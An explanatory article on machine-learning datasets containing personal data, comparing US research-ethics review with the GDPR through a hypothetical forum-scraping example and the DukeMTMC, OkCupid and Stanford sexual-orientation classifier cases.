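# Machine-learning training datasets that contain personal data: research-ethics review and the GDPR

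## What research-ethics review and the GDPR ask of a dataset

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning system learns, such as labelled photographs, hospital records, recorded speech or text copied from websites. If the examples come from people, anyone who assembles or reuses the dataset may have to follow two sets of rules that developed separately. Research-ethics review protects people whom researchers study. A committee examines the project, usually before it starts, and can reject it. Data-protection law protects anyone whose information somebody else handles, for research or any other purpose. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018.

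Medical researchers and psychologists have worked with ethics committees for decades. Many people in machine learning come from mathematics and computer science, and Porter (2022) notes in *A Non-Expert's Introduction to Data Ethics for Mathematicians* that mathematical training has not traditionally covered data ethics.

### Ethics review in the United States and in Europe

The American system of research-ethics review has a single written code, which goes back to the National Research Act of July 1974. Congress passed the Act after press reports about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Act created a national commission to identify principles for ethical research on people. The commissioners met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, continued to deliberate monthly over a period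 of nearly four years, and published the Belmont Report on 18 April 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, which in practice leads to informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm and getting the most benefit for the least risk, which requires weighing the two. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from its results, and it governs how researchers choose their subjects. The report was written with patients, prisoners and children in mind, people whom a researcher would normally meet. The principles are harder to apply to someone whose holiday photograph ends up in a scraped image collection, since no researcher ever approached them.

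The binding text is the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, or Common Rule. Federal agencies issued it in 1991, amended it in 2005 and revised it in 2017, according to HHS's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*. It covers research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. It usually does not cover a company that builds a dataset with its own money, though many universities apply the same standards to all their research by policy.

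Whether a project falls under the Common Rule depends on how the rule defines research and a human subject. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains and uses information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or biospecimens. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2020) prints the same definition in the official code.

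Whether a project that uses a dataset counts as human subjects research depends mostly on whether the information is "identifiable" and "private". Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is, or if the person's identity is attached to it. If a lab interacts with nobody and collects only public posts, or only records of people it cannot readily identify, its project is "not human subjects research", however many people the dataset describes. Identification gets easier with time, so the rule requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

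A project with human subjects may still be exempt. The most important exemption for datasets covers secondary research, which is the reuse of information collected for another purpose. The researcher needs no consent if the identifiable information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects and does not contact or re-identify them. People dispute whether public availability should be enough, and the release of scraped dating profiles drew attention to that dispute.

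The remaining projects go to an ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. Members check that the researchers have kept risks low, that the risks are reasonable relative to the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are chosen fairly and give consent, and that privacy and confidentiality are protected. They can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

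Two limits on a board's work affect machine learning. Members should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks, so a board reviewing a collection of faces considers harm to the people in the photographs but not to strangers whom a later recognition system might misidentify. The board also need not keep reviewing a study once only data analysis remains, unless it decides otherwise, and training a model on data already collected looks very much like data analysis.

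Europe has no equivalent of the Common Rule that covers all fields. EU law requires ethics review for clinical trials of medicines; for other research, the requirements come from national statutes, funders' conditions and university policies, which vary considerably. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, mentions ethics committees only in passing in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted for public consultation on 15 April 2026. It describes ethical review as one sign that a project is genuine research and as one possible safeguard for the people in the data. Some countries link ethics review to data protection more closely. In Sweden, researchers who process sensitive personal data need ethical approval even if they never meet a participant, and the EDPB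 cites the Swedish act as an example of a national law meant to permit the research use of such data.

### The GDPR

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the data subject, whether the information is secret or on a public website. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018), a paper on whether trained models can themselves count as personal data, gives dynamic IP addresses, browser fingerprints and smart-meter readings as examples. Processing includes almost anything one can do with such data, even consulting or erasing them, so a lab that collects personal data or trains a model on them is processing them.

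The GDPR's test of identifiability is wider than that of the American Common Rule. Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph in *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017), covers all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, whereas the Common Rule's test depends on what the investigator can readily ascertain. Pseudonymised data, which lack direct identifiers but can be linked to individuals using a key or other information held elsewhere, generally remain personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to the process of anonymising personal data.

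The controller is responsible for the data. This is the person or body that decides why and how to process it, which in research is typically the university, hospital or company. According to the EDPB, individual researchers generally act under the controller's authority. An organisation that helped decide the purpose and essential method in the research protocol can be a controller without ever seeing the data.

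Under Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, a controller must:

- process data lawfully, fairly and transparently
- collect them for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes
- hold only the data that the purpose requires
- keep them accurate
- keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary
- keep them secure
- be able to prove all of this.

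The GDPR lets a controller treat further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and keep data for longer, provided that it adopts suitable safeguards. This does not settle whether the controller has a legal basis for the further processing. For example, a university that collected data with consent for one study cannot assume that the same consent covers the next.

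Article 6 lists six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. For research, the EDPB regards consent, legal obligation, public interest and legitimate interests as the main candidates. The public-interest basis requires a law, such as a statute that gives universities the task of research. A private body can also use this basis if the statute covers it. A controller relying on legitimate interests needs no such law, but it must have a real interest, need the data for that interest, and find that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the interest. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks.

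Article 9 bans the processing of special-category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, political opinions and religious beliefs, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions that matter most for datasets are explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research under an EU or national law that provides safeguards. A controller needs an exception in addition to an Article 6 basis. The ban also covers inferred data. As Veale and colleagues point out, a model that infers someone's illness from their shopping creates health data, so whoever runs it needs an exception. Member states may add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so a dataset that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

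Whether the GDPR applies depends mainly on the controller. Under Article 3, which Gibraltar Laws reproduces in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the regulation covers a controller's processing in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the data subjects live. It also covers a controller with no EU establishment if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. The common shorthand that the GDPR protects every EU resident's data worldwide, which Veale and colleagues use in their outline, is therefore too broad. Article 83 caps fines for breaches of the principles, the legal bases or data subjects' rights at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is half that for breaches of many organisational duties. Each member state decides whether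 its authorities may fine public bodies, which matters to public universities.

Some of these requirements may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and to "streamline AI training", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in the European Parliament as still far apart. As of December 2026 the Omnibus is not law, and the existing text of the GDPR applies.

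### The two systems side by side

The American rule stands for ethics review in this comparison, because European practice varies by country.

| | Ethics review under the Common Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Living people whom a researcher studies | Any living person whose data someone processes |
| What triggers it | Research with human subjects that a participating US federal agency conducts, funds or regulates | Processing of personal data within the regulation's territorial reach |
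| Who decides | The review board | The controller first; data-protection authorities and courts if someone complains or an authority investigates |
| When | Before the research starts, with later reviews for some projects | Before collection, and for as long as the controller holds the data |
| What the decision-maker examines | Risk against benefit, choice of subjects, consent, confidentiality | Purpose, legal basis, Article 9 exception, amount of data, notice, security, people's rights |
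| Sanction | Suspension or end of approval; loss of federal funding | Fines, orders to stop or to erase, compensation claims |

A good deal of the confusion in practice comes from the difference in who decides. A researcher under the Common Rule can get a letter that settles the matter. The GDPR has no general equivalent, so the university makes its own judgement, records it, and may have to defend it years later before an authority that disagrees.

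Board approval is therefore weak evidence that a project complies with data protection law. The board's members have considered risks to subjects, but they may not have discussed whether the university has a legal basis for processing the data or has told people about it. A finding that a project is exempt is even weaker evidence, since it means only that the full review does not apply. The Common Rule does not override foreign laws that give subjects additional protection. Likewise, a legal basis under the GDPR does not replace the ethical approval that a national statute, a funder or a journal may require.

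Research-ethics review and the GDPR can support each other. A controller may count ethical review among its safeguards, and the EDPB suggests that it first check whether the existing ethics board provides sufficient oversight of the data processing. The controller remains responsible, however, and an ethics committee does not become a controller merely because researchers consulted it on the protocol.

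### Consent to research and consent to data processing

Research ethics and the GDPR use the word "consent" for different things. A person who consents to take part in research agrees to procedures such as an interview, a blood sample or hours of filming. The EDPB connects this agreement with human dignity and personal integrity, and treats it as an ethical or legal requirement from outside the GDPR. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A signed participation form does not always meet the GDPR's conditions for consent, and often falls short of the explicit consent that a controller would need for health data.

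An American ethics board can waive consent to research, whereas GDPR consent cannot be waived, though a controller that cannot obtain it may look for another legal basis. A university can ask patients to agree to join a study and then rely on its public-interest task, rather than consent, to process their data. The EDPB advises against using consent as a legal basis where there is doubt that people can refuse freely, as with prisoners, pupils or the unemployed.

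The Common Rule and the GDPR also differ on what happens to data when a person withdraws. The Common Rule lets participants leave a study at any time without penalty, but it imposes no general duty to delete data already collected. Under the GDPR, when a person withdraws consent, the controller must stop any processing based on that consent. It must also delete or anonymise the data unless another legal basis justifies keeping them.

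Both systems also recognise broad consent, which covers future studies not yet designed, but a form that satisfies one system may not satisfy the other. The Common Rule requires a general description of the types of research and allows indefinite storage and use. The EDPB would not accept "scientific research" as a purpose. It expects a defined field, such as cancer research, plus extra safeguards, such as continuing information about new projects. A researcher may put both consent requests on one form if people can clearly tell them apart.

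### An example: ten thousand posts about narcolepsy

A hypothetical lab at a public university in an EU country copies 10,000 posts, with usernames, from an open web forum about narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. It uses the posts to train a classifier, a program that estimates whether the writer of a new post has the disorder. The US National Institutes of Health pays part of the cost, so the lab must deal with the Common Rule as well as the GDPR.

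The project is research under the Common Rule because the lab plans to publish a method that others can use. The lab copies web pages and does not interact with the posters, so they are human subjects only if it obtains identifiable private information. Some usernames probably identify people, because many people use the same name on several sites. But any visitor can read the forum, and posters can hardly expect that nobody will, so the information is not private. The posters are therefore not human subjects, and the project does not need a board's review. If the lab had joined a members-only group where patients write for one another, the posts would look private, and the lab would need an exemption or a board's approval, probably with a waiver of consent.

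The university's ethics committee may reach a different conclusion, depending on the country. In Sweden, the project would need ethics review because of the health data alone.

Under the GDPR, the first question is whether the posts are personal data, which they can be even on an open forum. A username is an online identifier. Deleting it offers limited protection, because anyone can paste a sentence from a post into a search engine and find the original thread. The university is established in the EU, so the regulation protects every poster, including those in Ohio. The controller is the university, not the doctoral student who wrote the scraping program.

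Next, the project needs a legal basis. Asking every poster for consent would be slow, and many accounts will be dormant. A public university can't rely on legitimate interests when carrying out its official tasks, so it would need to use the public-interest basis, if national law gives it a research mission. A private institute with the same project could try legitimate interests.

The posts describe people's illness, so the lab also needs an Article 9 exception. The EDPB works through a similar case, in which a private institute studies health data from public social-media profiles. The institute checks the platform's settings, finds that profiles become public only if users choose it, and concludes that the users have manifestly made the data public. It then pseudonymises the data, informs the users through the platform and lets them object. On many forums, though, there is no such setting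 and every post is public. A clear warning before posting might be enough, but a line deep in the terms of use probably would not be. The exception also cannot cover a mother's description of her son's attacks, because he did not make the information public himself. The lab would have to find and remove such posts, so a national research law, where one exists, is the safer basis for the whole dataset.

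The posters also have a right to know that the lab is using their data. The lab did not collect the data from them directly, so it must inform them afterwards, unless that would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. Disproportionate effort is hard to argue if the forum has a messaging system. This duty can conflict with American research-ethics rules. In the case of the members-only group, the lab might rely on the American exemption for information recorded without identifiers, and one condition of that exemption is that the investigator does not contact the subjects. On a plain reading, the lab would lose the exemption by sending the message that the GDPR calls for.

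Before training, the lab should replace the usernames with codes, restrict access to the raw posts and, given the health data, probably carry out a written impact assessment. For as long as the lab holds the data, a poster may object or ask for erasure. The university would struggle to refuse on research grounds, since losing a few of the 10,000 posts is unlikely to seriously impair the study. Under the Common Rule, the poster is not a human subject and has no such rights.

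The classifier may remain in use after the project ends. Suppose an insurer later runs it on the posts of people applying for cover. Even in a full review, an American board should not have considered that possibility when weighing the risks. Under the GDPR, the insurer would be creating health data about each applicant and would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception.

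## Duke University's campus video dataset: approved, withdrawn, still in use

In March 2014 computer scientists at Duke University in North Carolina filmed people walking across campus between lectures. The university's ethics board had approved the study, but the researchers departed from the approved plan and later put the video on a public website. Duke took the website down in 2019, after outside investigators traced who was using the data. In November 2026 researchers with no connection to Duke were still publishing systems trained on the images.

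### The recording and the approved plan

DukeMTMC is named after multi-target, multi-camera tracking, which means following many people from one camera's view to another's. *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) describes eight fixed cameras that each recorded 85 minutes of high-definition video, more than 2 million frames in all. Five people spent a year marking pedestrians' paths by hand. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office supported the work, and the paper lists sports, security and surveillance as applications.

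Counts of the people filmed vary. Ristani and colleagues give more than 2,700, while Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, found 1,812 in the annotation file. The usual figure is about 2,000.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the research at Duke, described the arrangements in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. He wrote that his team put posters at every entrance to the filming area, with an email address and a phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody got in touch. The newspaper's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), responding to readers who had asked about consent forms, pointed out that he did not mention any.

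Michael Schoenfeld, then Duke's vice president for public affairs, gave the university's account in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset available only on request, but the team filmed outdoors, around the university chapel, and let anyone download the data. Tomasi accepted both points. He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidelines, but that he had failed to consult its members at critical stages and they were not to blame.

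The outdoor filming may be the less serious departure. Schoenfeld also told the newspaper that outdoor campus areas are public spaces where anyone may take a photograph. A team that proposed from the start to film a public square without speaking to anyone might therefore have learned that the Common Rule required no board approval. Access on request mattered more, because Duke would then have known who held the footage.

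### Exposure and takedown

The dataset was free to download for about two and a half years. Researcher Adam Harvey and technologist Jules LaPlace then examined it for MegaPixels, their project on face datasets. They searched for papers that cited DukeMTMC, checked which ones had used the data, and located the institutions behind them. According to the Duke Chronicle, they verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime. The New York Times had listed all four companies as suppliers of facial recognition software to Chinese police. Harvey also lists work by or for the US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft. He notes that all these uses fit the dataset's original aim of advancing multi-camera tracking.

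The Financial Times ran its own investigation. Duke's ethics board began to look into the project only after such reports, and the university took the website down on 25 April 2019. Schoenfeld said of those who had already downloaded the video, "We have no way of knowing how it was used". The people filmed did not know either. The newspaper could not find a list of them, and there may not be one, since tracking people in video does not require their names.

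### How much use continued after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured what the withdrawal achieved. They chose three datasets from a list of 54 for face and person recognition. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about 10 million web images of supposed celebrities, were the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs from 2007, was the most cited overall. They then listed derivatives of each, meaning datasets that reuse the images or add labels to them, and models trained on them. In December 2020 they collected papers citing the originals or the more popular derivatives, and sampled 20% or 400 papers, whichever was smaller, spread across publication years. Peng read the 946 different papers in the sample and recorded which dataset or model each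 one had used.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Withdrawn April 2019 | Withdrawn April 2019 | Available; disclaimer added 2019 |
| Citing papers collected | 1,393 | 1,404 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 275 | 276 | 400 |
| Uses in 2020 within the sample | 73 | 54 | Not withdrawn |
| Licence | Sharing and adaptation allowed, non-commercial only | Non-commercial research, no redistribution | None |

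The sample is a fifth of the collection, so the 2020 figures correspond to roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M. These figures miss some uses, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative. But they may exaggerate how many people ignored the withdrawal, because some teams with papers in 2020 will have started work before April 2019 or had a manuscript under review by then.

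Almost none of this use involved the file that Duke had taken down. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 involved derived datasets, and 63 of those involved DukeMTMC-reID, which remained free to download. Its makers had cropped the pedestrians out of the video to create a test for person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. In an earlier post by the same team, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, at least 116 of the 135 later papers they found had also used derived datasets. The most common way to use MS-Celeb-1M was through a model already trained on its images, which accounted for 26 of its 54 uses in 2020 and did not require the user to handle the photographs.

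Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 enabled a new application that raised its own ethical questions. Examples are DukeMTMC-reID and a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with face masks drawn on, for recognising people who cover their faces. Seven derivatives added labels, including gender, race or ethnicity, and in some cases "attractiveness". Others cleaned or aligned the pictures.

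The datasets' licences did little to prevent their continued use. DukeMTMC came with a Creative Commons licence that let anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, so the makers of DukeMTMC-reID had permission. A ban on commercial use also leaves governments free to use the data. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited redistribution, but people redistributed it anyway. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, of which only three kept the non-commercial condition. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. The researchers could not determine whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and they describe their evidence on commercial use as anecdotal.

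Microsoft and Duke made the problem worse by the way they withdrew their datasets. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Duke's web address stopped working, and Tomasi's explanation appeared only in the student newspaper. Neither institution asked people to stop using the data. By contrast, the creators of Tiny Images, which was withdrawn over offensive labels, asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

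### Papers from 2025 and 2026

DukeMTMC-reID is still a standard test. Zhou and Chen (2026) train and test a new method on it in *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification*, a paper from November. They describe the dataset as widely used, with 36,411 images of 1,404 people, and do not mention its withdrawal. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) also reports results on it, and *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes it among nine datasets for comparing models.

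In *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on three Duke-derived datasets, although they noted that the creators had abandoned the data over privacy. They promised not to release the related code or trained models, which closes off one route by which the data spread. But they still published their scores, which gives other teams a reason to run the same test when they want to claim an improvement.

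Researchers still use the dataset for two practical reasons. First, it lets them compare new methods with older ones. Zhou and Chen compare their method with eleven earlier ones, each with a score on DukeMTMC-reID, and a team that drops the dataset loses those comparisons. Second, few datasets have the labels that some studies need. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025), a study of which visible attributes help a system recognise someone, uses Duke's images because only they and one other collection have suitable labels.

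Researchers can build replacements, though. *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025) presents a dataset of 1,930 people, made with ethics approval, public notices and explicit consent. Its makers obscured the faces, deleted the raw footage and require users to sign an agreement. A new dataset initially lacks a long record of published scores.

A handful of papers is too few to estimate a rate, and Peng and colleagues' count ends in 2020. Medical researchers have also kept using data after it was called into question. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Scientific Reports retracted two papers because nobody could confirm the origin and validity of the public datasets behind them. One of those datasets, a table of health data for predicting strokes, stayed online, and researchers kept training clinical models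 on it.

### Why one review does not control later use

Duke's ethics board approved a plan to share the dataset on request. The researchers released it publicly without telling the board, which learned of the release from the press years after the filming. The failure was partly one of enforcement, and checks by the board could have prevented some of the harm. If the team had kept to access on request, Duke would have had a list of recipients and could have written to them in 2019.

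Even so, a diligent board would have had little influence over the rest. The Common Rule excludes long-range effects, so the board could not have counted the spread of surveillance technology as a risk. The approval also bound only Duke's researchers. An American university would probably decide that a new project that only downloads DukeMTMC-reID involves no human subjects, and the review system does not cover a company in Shenzhen. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop treating a board's approval as proof that a dataset is ethical. Ethics boards had cleared all three of the campus recording projects discussed in Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019), at Duke, Stanford and the University of Colorado.

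### Controls after release, and what they cost

Peng and colleagues propose that responsibility continue after publication, a task they call stewardship, and that dataset creators, users and conference committees share it.

Access on request is the strongest control in the proposal. At a minimum, users must accept terms before downloading. For riskier data, the creators decide case by case who gets access, as the organisers did for the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest that used sensitive data about families. The terms can also require users to get permission for new derivatives, except types approved in advance. Such a clause would have mattered at Duke, because access on request alone does not stop an approved recipient from posting a cropped copy.

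A data steward monitors how people use the dataset and updates its documentation, licence or access rules. Either the creators or an independent organisation can take this role. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) expresses doubt that such organisations would get funding or recognition in a field that rewards record scores.

A persistent identifier is a permanent code, like a journal article's DOI, that leads to a dataset's record even after the files are gone. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had one. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address for their data, and in 42 of 446 cases the team could not work out which dataset the researchers had used.

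A retraction notice should say that people ought to stop using the data and why, and it should appear wherever copies and derivatives remain. Experience with retracted papers suggests that such notices would have only a modest effect. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of retracted papers, 397 of which were in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly literature. Other researchers had cited 212 of these (53%) in work published at least a year after the retraction, although OpenAlex correctly flags nearly all of them as retracted.

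A notice works better if somebody checks for it. Peng and colleagues want conference committees to make authors name their datasets, justify the choice and confirm that nobody has retracted them. Publishers have begun to act after publication. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, the publisher retracted five papers and planned to retract 33 more over a collection of children's photographs, which its maker had downloaded from websites about autism. Most academics want benchmark scores so that they can publish, so a rule at submission would probably achieve more than any notice on a website, though it would not reach companies that never publish.

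The objection to gated access is that it most burdens those with the fewest resources. An open download is free for a small lab, whereas a signed agreement may require a lawyer's time, and a steward who judges requests individually may favour well-known institutions. Results are also harder to reproduce if a reviewer cannot get the data, or if the steward has changed jobs and nobody answers. Ristani and colleagues released DukeMTMC partly so that teams could compare systems on the same material. Peng and colleagues raise two further problems. Dataset creators told them that the work already earns little credit and that a duty of stewardship could discourage it further, and removing a dataset altogether prevents critics from studying what went into systems that people still use.

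These burdens are a good reason to match the controls to the risk. A set of traffic-sign photographs hardly needs someone to control access, but the case for it is strong when the pictures show 2,000 people who never agreed to publication. A shared host could also handle the paperwork for small labs and remain in place after a dataset's creator moves on. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan suggests a version of this for a proposed public computing and data facility for American academics.

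### Who would answer under the GDPR

The GDPR probably did not apply to Duke, because the filming took place in North Carolina, four years before the regulation came into effect, and concerned behaviour on an American campus. If it did apply, Duke would be the controller for both the filming and the publication, since it decided to do both. But the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy, where two of the five authors worked, could share responsibility for the period from May 2018, when the dataset was still online, if it helped to decide the purpose and essential methods.

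A university in the EU that downloads DukeMTMC-reID today is a controller in its own right. It needs its own legal basis, and it must inform the people in the pictures or show that an exception applies. Neither Duke's ethics approval nor the Creative Commons licence, which deals with copyright, meets these requirements. The university's obligations are less clear when a release consists of links to images rather than the images themselves.

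People in the pictures could ask each such university to erase their images, but they would first have to find out that it had a copy. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller that has made personal data public and must then erase them at someone's request has to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants their copies erased too. Duke sent no such message when it closed the website, and DukeMTMC-reID stayed online.

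## Dating-profile datasets: is public data free to use?

Unlike the students whom Duke filmed, people on a dating site write profiles and post photographs for strangers to see. In 2016 two Danish researchers published the answers of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. A year later two researchers at Stanford University announced a program that estimated from dating-site photographs whether a person was gay. Both teams defended themselves by pointing out that the data were already public.

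### The OkCupid release

Emil Kirkegaard, then a master's student at Aarhus University, and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær gathered the OkCupid profiles between November 2014 and March 2015. According to Sophos' *Published personal data on 70,000 OkCupid users taken down after DMCA order* (2016), they used a scraper, a program that saves information from websites, and did not ask OkCupid or its users for permission. Vice reported in *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* that they took usernames, ages, genders, locations, religious views and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions. In May 2016 they posted the file on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share data. Gorcenski pointed out in *When Open Science Isn't* that the file listed complete usernames alongside answers about sexual preferences and health habits.

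There is no record that an ethics committee reviewed the project. Danish law requires committee review mainly for health research, so the project probably did not need it.

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær built a test of cognitive ability from 14 of the dating questions and reported that people who scored higher tended to be less religious and more interested in politics. They did not need usernames for this analysis. CIPR's *Zimmer Discusses OkCupid Data Release and Ethics of Big Data Research* records Kirkegaard's answer when he was asked whether he had tried to anonymise the data: "No. Data is already public." He submitted the paper to Open Differential Psychology, a journal he edited, according to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016).

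After an outcry, the Open Science Framework put the file behind a password, Fortune (2016) reported. OkCupid then filed a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law under which websites remove copied material when the owner complains, and the file was taken down. The users played no part in its removal. As at Duke, the takedown did not remove the copies. One posted in July 2021 "for educational purposes" has 68,371 records.

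Teachers and researchers also use an older OkCupid dataset, which covers 59,946 people near San Francisco. According to OpenML, a site that hosts a version of it, the company's president gave permission on condition that the data remain public. This permission dealt with the company's possible objections, but it does not show whether the users would have agreed.

### The Stanford classifier

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski asked whether ordinary face-recognition software reveals more than identity. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they started with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating site and kept those that showed a single, clear face. That left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with equal numbers of men and women and of gay and straight users. All were white, and the labels came from what users declared on the site.

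Wang and Kosinski ran each picture through VGG-Face, a neural network that others had trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. The network turns a face into a list of numbers, and they fitted a statistical model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. They published the results in 2018 as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*.

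Stanford's ethics board approved the study, and later allowed the researchers to post anonymised data. The paper drew protests in September 2017, and one of the journal's editors confirmed to The Outline that it was under further ethical review (*That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review*). The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, checked the researchers' documents to confirm that the board had vetted the study, and cleared the paper the same month. Wang and Kosinski handled the data more carefully than the Danish team. They removed some variables, added random noise to others, and asked people to use the file only to replicate their results.

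### What the accuracy figures measure

Wang and Kosinski reported that their classifier had an area under the curve (AUC) of 81% for men and 71% for women. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay person a higher score than a randomly chosen straight person. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Who or what judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski: network, one photo per person | 81% | 71% |
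| The same network, five photos per person | 91% | 83% |
| Outline of the face only | 75% | 63% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Leuner: network, new photos | 68% | 77% |
| The same new photos, heavily blurred | 63% | 72% |

Leuner's figures come from *A Replication Study* (2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria that used 20,910 photographs from dating sites and did not limit them by race or country.

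The AUC does not measure how often the classifier would be right about a man chosen at random from the population, because gay men are a minority of the population but half of the men in the test pairs. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and the 91% classifier. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are nine of the top ten.

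If someone labelled those 100 men gay and everyone else straight, they would mislabel 76 men, 53 of them straight and 23 gay. Labelling all 1,000 men straight would mislabel only 70. Kosinski and Wang accept that their classifier can do worse than this, but reply that the comparison misses the point, because a police force that wanted to persecute gay men would care about the top of the list, where the classifier does much better than chance. The example suggests that the police would also accuse many straight men if they worked further down the list.

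### What followed, and whether the classifier reads faces

Two American gay rights groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the study "junk science". They also said it had not been peer reviewed, but Inside Higher Ed noted that it had. Later critics made stronger arguments, mostly about what the program had detected.

In an early version of the paper, Wang and Kosinski wrote that their results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb affect both sexual orientation and face shape. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell found simpler explanations in the study's composite pictures. For instance, the composite straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow. They added that camera angle changes the apparent size of a chin or forehead, and that people choose the angle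 of their selfies.

Leuner tested some of these explanations, with mixed results. Head angle did not correlate with orientation in his photographs, and his models still worked when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. But a model that saw only heavily blurred pictures did almost as well as the full network. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang (not the Stanford author) classified people better than chance from just a thin border of background around the face, or from three numbers giving the brightness of each colour channel. Much of the signal therefore probably comes from how people present themselves on a dating site. Kosinski and Wang now write that their study is not about the origins of sexual orientation.

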